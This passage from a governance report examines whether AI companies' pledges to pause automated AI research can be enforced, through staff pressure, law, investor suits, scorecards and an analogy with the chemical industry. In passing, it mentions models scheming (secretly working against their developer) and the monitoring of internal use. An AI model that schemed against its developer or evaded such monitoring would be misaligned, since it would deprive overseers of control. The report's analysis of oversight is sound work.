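Signing was also fairly safe. Amodei and four other Anthropic founders signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and its chief research officer, so most signatories were agreeing with their bosses. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes disagreement among the signatories. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking. John Schulman, of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted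 the labs to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. The letter makes it easier for staff at rival companies to believe that others share their worries, which matters in a stag hunt, but it doesn't show how many would stop work.

*‘Gambling with our lives’* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in protest in September, saying that people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all", and that a senior colleague publicly agreed. That colleague, Hubinger, had defended RSPs three years earlier. Coxon later pledged to donate his Anthropic equity, Mowshowitz notes in *AI #195*. His willingness to give up his job and shares is good evidence that he believed his own warning.

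Hours before the resignation, OpenAI's vice-president of research, Aidan Clark, wrote that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast (Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings*, 2026). Within days, Amodei published an essay with his first call to pace frontier AI development, and promised to admit outside evaluators. Staff pressure may have contributed, but Amodei had signed the July letter and could already have been planning the essay.

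By late November the warnings were more specific. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the companies. Some insiders thought the companies should stop training new models entirely, and some employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety. The sources were anonymous, and the article does not show how common these views were.

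The companies were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, which would not stop automated research. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

Lawmakers responded quickly. Representative Greg Casar said Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to wait until the next year to act. Even if staff cannot punish the company themselves, they can therefore make outsiders more likely to notice a problem. The clearest case of staff influencing a decision is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back after its own researchers raised concerns, though OpenAI's leaders still made that decision themselves.

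Whistleblower law gives staff some protection. California's SB 53 protects employees who work on the most serious safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Other California law protects employees more generally when they report a suspected legal violation. These rules help employees who find that the company has broken a promise the law makes binding, but offer less to those who object that the company has weakened its promise, since that is usually legal.

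### A strike that automation could defeat

One proposal would let researchers pause even if their employers did not. Each would pledge to stop capabilities work for a set number of months, but only if enough colleagues across the frontier companies made the same pledge. A website would publish the number of pledges at each company without naming the companies. When the total reached the required number, those who had pledged would take leave or refuse to work on anything except safety.

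The proposal addresses the fear of walking out alone, but not the fear of being fired. Many researchers at American companies are foreign, and those on H-1B work visas generally have 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing a job. The organisers would also have to check that pledgers worked at these companies without revealing their identities to their employers. One reader of the proposal estimated that less trusted developers were only two to five months behind, so a year-long stoppage would need those developers' staff to join too.

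Automation weakens the threat. Let *f* be the fraction of researchers who stop, and *a* the share of their work that AI, or colleagues using AI, can take over. The company then loses this fraction of its research progress:

$$f(1-a)$$

The table applies this to a six-month stoppage, treating all researchers as equally important.

| Researchers who stop | AI takes over none of their work | Half | 90% |
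|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.6 weeks of progress lost | 1.3 weeks | 0.3 weeks |
| 30% | 7.8 weeks | 3.9 weeks | 0.8 weeks |
| 60% | 15.6 weeks | 7.8 weeks | 1.6 weeks |

In August 2026 people were still involved in all of Anthropic's research, so a large walkout would have hurt the company. But those who stayed could have supervised more of the work that Claude already led. One of the two definitions of Anthropic's AI research threshold is met when models could replace all of a company's researchers. At that point *a* is close to 1 and a strike would achieve almost nothing.

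Staff who want to enforce a pause at that threshold therefore have to act before the company reaches it, when the evidence of danger is weaker and colleagues are harder to persuade. They could use their leverage then to demand a lasting commitment, such as a duty to pause in the company's charter or in a contract with an outside body.

Anthropic's employees have some formal votes. Mowshowitz explains that they receive special shares almost entirely in proportion to the stock they pledge to charity. But these shares carry votes only on special matters.

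### How a promise becomes a legal duty

A voluntary pledge can gain legal force if a law requires the company to follow its published policy, or if the company makes false claims about that policy to customers or investors.

| Route | What the company must do | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Follow its published framework and make no materially false statements about it | Up to $1 million per violation |
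| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish and follow a safety framework | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, with fines for general-purpose models from August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks; following the Code of Practice helps show compliance | Up to 3% of yearly worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| American deceptive-practice law | Not mislead customers about things that matter to them | Usually an order first, then fines for breaking it |
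| American securities law | Tell investors the truth about material facts | Compensation for investors' losses |

The state fines are tiny for Anthropic, which takes in $1 million about every eight minutes at its third-quarter rate. A court might count several violations, but it would need to find thousands for the fines to match the cost of a three-month pause.

The European fine is larger. Three per cent of Anthropic's revenue for the year to September 2026 would be just over $1 billion, still less than the low estimate of that pause's cost. The European Commission can also order a company to take a model off the European market, which could cost far more. But the company could keep using the model for research in California.

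The company also chooses which of its promises are legally enforceable. Anthropic's transparency page lists both its RSP and its Frontier Compliance Framework, but a promise to delay is much harder to enforce under SB 53 if it appears only in the RSP.

An early dispute shows how much the wording matters. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without misalignment safeguards that the company's framework seemed to require for a model at the High level of hacking capability. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had complied. No fine is publicly known.

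Deceptive-practice law can apply to statements outside the compliance framework. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long used it to enforce companies' privacy promises. Facebook settled one such case in 2012, and in 2019 agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order. A pause pledge would be harder to enforce, because the FTC would have to show that the pledge mattered to customers' decisions. It would be harder still if the company openly withdrew the pledge before breaking it, because customers would have had notice.

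An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The FTC can force companies it investigates to hand over internal records, but this investigation does not appear to have led to a case over a pause pledge by December.

Private plaintiffs are also bringing new lawsuits against AI companies over loss of control, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks, and Mowshowitz says some plaintiffs want courts to make the companies stop. These suits are based on the danger itself, so they might succeed even against a company that had made no pledge.

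### What investors can enforce

Securities law has already produced useful information, since Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met its AI research threshold. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, says only that Anthropic did not think this model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both documents can be right, since one is about a single model and the other is about the company's future research. But someone who read only the system card would have missed the more important fact, that the company had met its threshold.

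The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can ask a company to substantiate its claims or say more about risks before it goes public. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* cautions that not every change between drafts comes from such a request, so the SEC may not have prompted the threshold disclosure.

The penalties for lying to investors are large. If a false statement in the prospectus caused even a 1% fall in the value of shares sold for $81 billion, buyers could claim about $810 million. But the threat of such claims is no reason to expect a pause, because a company can avoid them by telling investors truthfully that it has decided to go ahead.

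Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) identifies it as a Delaware public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public benefit. In a listed company of this kind, holders of $2 million in shares can also sue to enforce that duty. At the closing price on 30 November, that was about 19,000 Anthropic shares. Delaware law protects directors who make an informed and disinterested decision that a reasonable person could approve, so the board would probably win unless it had ignored the danger altogether.

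As of December 2026, no regulator appears to have punished a developer for breaking a pause pledge. The American government made Anthropic suspend two models in the summer, but it used export controls to do so. The government can clearly halt a company, but it is less certain that it would do so over automated research, because the harm would spread beyond that company. Martin cites a projection that spending on AI infrastructure could reach 2.5% of American GDP in 2027.

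### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on superintelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, judges six ways of governing AI by whether outsiders can see what a company does, whether an independent body can demand an explanation, and whether that body has shown that it can impose consequences. The American regulator of medical devices does well because it publishes its decisions, consults advisory committees and can withdraw a product. Voluntary commitments by AI companies have the weakest design of the six. Rost made all the ratings alone and offers the results as hypotheses, but the difference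 between the device regulator and voluntary commitments is hard to dispute.

An auditor under the accord might help meet the first requirement, but nobody has the power to meet the third. The accord could still gain some force indirectly, because a company that falsely advertised that it had been audited would risk a deceptive-practice case.

### What happened in the chemical industry

The American chemical industry tried something similar after the Bhopal disaster of 1984, when a gas leak at a pesticide plant in India killed thousands of people. Its trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1988 and made joining it a condition of membership. Companies promised to follow principles and detailed codes on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. They reported their own progress, and the association did not require outside checks in those years.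 It relied on peer pressure to get members to comply.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) studied the results using data from 1987 to 1996 in the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register in which American plants must report their releases of toxic chemicals. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business, because large plants pollute more even when they are carefully run.

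Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to join, so members had more room to improve, yet they improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that some companies had used membership as cover, and that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions. The association later required outside certification.

The study cannot prove that the programme itself slowed members down, because companies chose whether to join, and those that did may have differed from the rest in ways the data did not capture. But it is good evidence that outsiders could infer little about a company's later conduct from its signing up.

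The comparison with AI is imperfect. A handful of AI companies can watch each other more easily than well over a hundred chemical companies could, and each suffers more from damage to the industry's shared reputation. But a chemical company could keep its promise gradually by fitting better equipment, whereas an AI company might have to stop its most valuable work all at once. King and Lenox could measure the failure only because a law had forced every plant, member or not, to report its pollution. AI companies have no equivalent public register of how fast their research is going or which models are doing it.

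### Signs that pressure works at the threshold

Anthropic's announcement on 10 November was a poor test of whether reputation, staff and regulators enforce the pledges, because Anthropic's pledge didn't require it to pause and so there was no breach to punish. OpenAI's promise to halt at the Critical level would be a better test, if the promise is still in the framework after the rewrite.

Dated records would be convincing evidence that a pledge had been enforced if they showed that executives had planned to keep using a model for research, that staff or a regulator objected by citing the pledge, and that the company then stopped. A pause that executives already wanted would be weak evidence of outside pressure. So would a resignation followed by a new safety policy, unless the records showed that the resignation had led to the policy.

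Customers could use their contracts to show in advance what breaking the pledge would cost. About 250 customers each brought Anthropic at least $10 million in the year to September, for a total of at least $2.5 billion. If their contracts let them cancel without charge when an independent evaluator found a breach, Anthropic would risk losing nearly as much as the low estimate of what a three-month pause would cost. The clause would also give customers a reason to read the pledge before signing.

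## What watchdogs and scorecards have measured

Several watchdog groups read companies' safety frameworks and publish grades or percentages for customers, few of whom will read a dozen frameworks before signing a contract. Most of these ratings cover far more than pausing, so a company's overall grade may be weak evidence of whether it would pause.

### The AI Safety Index

The broadest rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose fourth edition came out in July. The institute gathered evidence available up to 3 June on nine companies, using public documents and a survey, and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the domains they knew best, deciding for themselves which indicators mattered most. The institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades to get each company's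 overall grade.

The two domains relevant to pausing are Safety Frameworks, which covers the published policies, and Existential Safety, which covers a company's plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds people, including how it monitors models during internal use. On the grading scale, an A is worth 4.0.

| Company | Overall | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B− | D+ |
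| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C− | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F |

The other four companies (China's Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, and France's Mistral) had not published a framework, and all failed on Existential Safety.

The index has no separate grade for pausing or for automated AI research, but the reviewers commented on both. One credited Anthropic with strong tests of its models' ability to do research autonomously. Another complained of "gaping holes" in xAI's testing, which included no data on AI research. The institute advised Anthropic to reverse its February retreat on pausing and Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding".

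Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with the finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause. The evidence is uneven. Anthropic's change is beyond dispute. For the other three, the detailed part of the index relies on one reviewer's comments. The reviewer objected to OpenAI's competitor clause, judged that Google DeepMind had in effect voided its earlier pause commitments, and said Meta had backslid too. OpenAI's clause does weaken its pledge, but its framework still requires it to halt at the Critical level, so a reader who took the headline to mean that all four companies had dropped their pledges would be wrong about OpenAI.

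Anthropic's overall score barely changed after the company dropped its promise to pause training if its security was not ready. It scored 2.64 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that July while the promise was still in place, and 2.66 a year later. A promise to halt falls under one of the four indicators in one of the index's six domains. If reviewers weighted the indicators equally, marking Anthropic down by a whole letter on that indicator would lower its overall score by only 1/24 of a point, or about 0.04, and a small improvement elsewhere would hide that. The indicators and the panel also changed a little between editions, so a difference this small doesn't show whether Anthropic got better or worse.

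The institute also campaigns on AI policy. In September, *We must pressure AI companies*, by its policy director (Brakel, 2026), called for governments to push companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately. Two of the index's indicators reward companies for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement against developing superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe. A company could do neither and still keep a promise to pause. The outside panel limits the institute's influence on the grades, although the institute chooses the panel and the indicators.

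### Half marks for a promise to halt

The French nonprofit SaferAI grades only the frameworks. Its founder, Siméon Campos, was an early critic of responsible scaling policies, so lenient grades would be surprising. In mid-2025 it gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had scored higher in October 2024, when SaferAI also gave credit for research papers and reports on individual models.

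In December 2025 Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI published the full method, with scores for twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. They took the criteria from practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A framework got 0% on a criterion it did not mention, 50% if it addressed it moderately but with important gaps, and 100% if it could hardly do better. Other team members checked the first round of scores, and the team published its reasons for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework that copied the other companies' best passage on every criterion would have scored 54%.

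One criterion is whether the company has a clear policy of pausing development when it cannot achieve the safeguards it requires. No company scored more than 50%, and eight of the twelve scored 25% or less. The table shows why the four highest scorers lost marks and whether the text they were scored on is still in force.

| Company, each with 50% | Why it lost marks | The text since then |
|---|---|---|
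| Anthropic | Clear on pausing training, weaker on deployment | Replaced in February 2026, without the general promise to pause |
| OpenAI | Nothing about withdrawing a model already in use | Still in force, though OpenAI has announced a rewrite |
| Meta | Applies only if the model would "uniquely enable" a threat | Revised by June 2026 |
| xAI | "May temporarily" shut a system down | Revised in June 2026 |

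Three of the four best-scoring promises to halt had therefore changed within about six months of the study. Google DeepMind and Microsoft, both among the eight low scorers, have also published new versions. The scores show what companies were willing to write in 2025, but only OpenAI's score applies to a pledge that anyone could invoke today. SaferAI updated its online ranking in July 2026.

Stelling and colleagues note that they checked whether a commitment was present, not whether it was any good. A company can therefore get credit for a precise threshold that takes effect too late. On self-improvement, for example, they singled out OpenAI for putting a number on its threshold, a fivefold speed-up, but on the earlier estimates that threshold might take effect only after more than two years' worth of progress.

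The study was better at detecting small changes in wording. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. In September 2025, Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function" and allowed itself to consider how much risk it was adding compared with its competitors. Both companies lost marks on the affected criteria.

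The study's results call for some caution. The authors disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates that came third with 24%. SaferAI also developed the scheme the criteria come from, so a company that managed risk well in some other way would score badly.

### How companies kept their White House promises

No company has had to halt under an AI research threshold, so researchers have looked at promises that have already come due. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on subjects such as testing models for dangers, protecting model weights and reporting publicly on safety. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked whether the companies had followed through.

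The study divided the commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. The search covered each company's own publications up to the end of 2024. A company scored 1 on an indicator if it had published enough evidence that it had done what it promised, and 0 if not.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with about 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before evidence collection ended. The top six companies, each with at least 60%, were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

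Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero. Some of them build few models and have little to protect, which Wang and colleagues treat as a fault in the commitments. For the overall average to be 17%, the other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) must have averaged a little over 50%. Their average is more relevant here because security is the main safeguard that OpenAI requires at its High level for self-improvement.

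The scores are better evidence of how much outsiders can confirm than proof that companies broke 47% of their promises. A zero may mean that a company did nothing, or that it did the work without disclosing it. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and companies have good reason not to reveal how they protect their weights from thieves. As a measure of what outsiders can confirm, the scores are discouraging. Eighteen months after the first companies signed, with the White House as witness, the public could confirm only about half of what signatories had promised.

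The study also can't show whether the commitments changed anything. OpenAI might have tested its models for dangers without promising to. Wang and colleagues had no companies outside the scheme for comparison, unlike King and Lenox in their study of the chemical industry.

None of the eight commitments asked a company to stop doing anything. Many, such as paying people who report vulnerabilities or supporting AI education, cost a large company very little. If outsiders can confirm only half of such promises, they have no reason to expect better from an expensive one, such as a pause.

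### Alleged breaches

The Midas Project, the watchdog that accused OpenAI of breaking California's law, follows conduct more directly. One of its trackers records whether the companies that signed at Seoul kept their promises, and another logs changes to their policies. Until September 2025, AI Lab Watch (2025), a project by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, graded companies on their practices as well as their documents.

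The case closest to a broken pause pledge concerns xAI. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4 without a model card, the report in which a developer describes a model and its tests, although xAI's draft framework had promised to share such results. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, and it published a card in August. More seriously, Stelling and colleagues, citing AI Lab Watch, report that Grok 4's results on hacking tests exceeded thresholds in the draft framework, and that the final version, published in August, omitted those thresholds.

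xAI could fairly say that a draft bound nobody, and it may have had other reasons for the change. But deleting a threshold soon after a model has passed it is just what a company would do if it wanted to avoid the consequences. No company has been caught doing this with an AI research threshold.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published its model card only weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of violating the commitments it had signed at Seoul. Google replied that it was keeping them, and had earlier described the first release as experimental. Nobody disputes the delay, but the two sides disagree about whether a model that the public can already use counts as released.

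Critics also objected when OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. OpenAI said the model was not at the frontier and did not need one.

In most of these cases, as in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the critics and the company agreed on what had happened but disagreed about the meaning of a word or phrase. No independent body has publicly ruled on any of them. Most of the complaints were also about missing documents, which are the easiest breaches to find because anyone can see when a company sells a model without publishing its report. If a company kept using a model for research after promising to stop, no missing document would alert outsiders. The short list of alleged breaches is therefore weak evidence that companies keep the rest of their promises.

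### How far the raters agree

The table compares three ratings from 2025 for the five companies that all three covered. The AI Safety Index uses a scale where an A is 4.0, and the other two use percentages.

| Company | Safety Index, July | Lab Watch, July | SaferAI study, December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 (1st) | 27% (1st) | 34% (1st) |
| OpenAI | 2.10 (2nd) | 17% (3rd) | 33% (2nd) |
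| Google DeepMind | 1.76 (3rd) | 21% (2nd) | 20% (4th) |
| xAI | 1.23 (4th) | 3% (5th) | 16% (5th) |
| Meta | 1.06 (5th) | 5% (4th) | 21% (3rd) |

All the raters ranked Anthropic first, but they disagreed about the other companies. Stelling and colleagues attribute Meta's third place to the explicit commitments in its framework. Google DeepMind does more safety research than Meta, which earned it credit in other ratings, but its framework relied more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary".

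The agreement on Anthropic is weaker evidence than three independent opinions would be, because the raters read many of the same documents. By 2026, the Future of Life Institute was also using SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its Safety Frameworks domain, and AI Lab Watch's record of published safety research for another domain.

The ranking also depends heavily on the weights. AI Lab Watch gave 27% of the total to risk assessment, where Anthropic scored 44%, and 14% to boosting safety research, where it scored 68%. Three of the other categories seem closer to what a company would need at an AI research threshold: preventing scheming (a model secretly working against its developer), preparing for extreme security, and planning. If only those three count, with the same relative weights, Google DeepMind leads with about 10%, followed by Anthropic with 5% and OpenAI with 1%. Anthropic's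 lead in the published ranking therefore came from work that might matter less when a pause was due. All three of these scores are very low, which matters more than which company leads.

Raters disagree about which companies have promised to halt development. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists eight developers with conditions for halting, and xAI is not among them. But xAI shares the top score on that criterion in SaferAI's study, for a heavily hedged sentence about shutting down a system. Five of the eight listed developers, including Google DeepMind, got 25% or less. *Common Elements* records whether a framework contains such conditions, whereas SaferAI rates how clear and binding they are. These assessments could support a count of eight, four, or no companies that have promised to halt.

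### Would a high score predict a pause?

Anthropic came first in all three ratings in 2025, then dropped its general promise to pause in February 2026. The raters had read the old policy correctly, but their grades did not reflect how easily Anthropic could replace it. SaferAI's study does include governance criteria, and Anthropic scored best on those too.

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two highest scorers in most of the ratings, are also the companies whose pauses in 2026 are best documented. The scores may pick out companies that are more willing to stop, but disclosure could also explain the match, because companies that publish more get higher scores and outsiders are more likely to hear about their pauses. A secretive company that stopped for a month would get no credit for it in the ratings or in the public record. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies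 report and has to assume the reports are true.

Averaging creates another problem, because strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. A pause pledge works more like a chain. The company has to recognise that it has reached the threshold, its pledge has to require a halt, and someone outside has to be able to tell whether it halted. If the three parts score $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$, a scorecard reports

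$$\frac{s_1+s_2+s_3}{3}$$

If each score were the chance that its part holds, and the parts were independent, the chance that the whole pledge works would be

$$s_1 \times s_2 \times s_3$$

If the three parts of a pledge score 90%, 90% and 10%, the average is 63% and the product is 8%. Real scores are not probabilities, and the parts of a pledge affect one another. But the example shows why a company can have a respectable average even if nobody could hold it to its word. A rater who cared mainly about pausing would do better to report the lowest score.

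The 2026 index covers evidence only up to 3 June, which was before the break-in at Hugging Face, nearly all of that year's pauses in training, and Anthropic's announcement that it had met its AI research threshold.

### Has a poor score changed a policy?

The Future of Life Institute says it publishes the index partly to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". The clearest response so far has been indifference. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Mistral, which came last, told AFP that the method did not suit its approach to developing models. xAI, whose overall grade fell from a D to an F, did not return the institute's survey for the first time since the first edition.

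Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the 2026 index after running more tests and publishing a more detailed framework, but the same index lists it among the companies that weakened their promises to pause. Pressure from scorecards may have encouraged the improvements, but a company can raise its grade by publishing more even as it weakens its commitments. Stelling and colleagues also mention the danger that public grades encourage companies to write strong commitments mainly for their reputation.

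Anthropic has not followed the institute's advice to restore its pause commitments. Version 3.4 of its policy took effect the day after Axios reported the grades, too soon to be a response, and was still in effect in mid-November.

OpenAI has come closest to following a recommendation. It had disclosed that outside testing was finished only after a period of broad internal use, and the Future of Life Institute advised it to assess the risks of such use beforehand. In November, OpenAI announced a review before internal deployment, which closely matches this advice. But after that summer's incidents, the company would probably have tightened its rules whatever grade it had received.

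No company appears to have said that it strengthened a pause pledge because of a score. Researchers could look for a smaller effect by comparing graded items with ungraded ones that would be about as hard for a company to fix. If companies improved the graded items more, the scores probably contributed. For that comparison, raters would need to publish their marks on pausing separately and rescore each framework on the day it changes.
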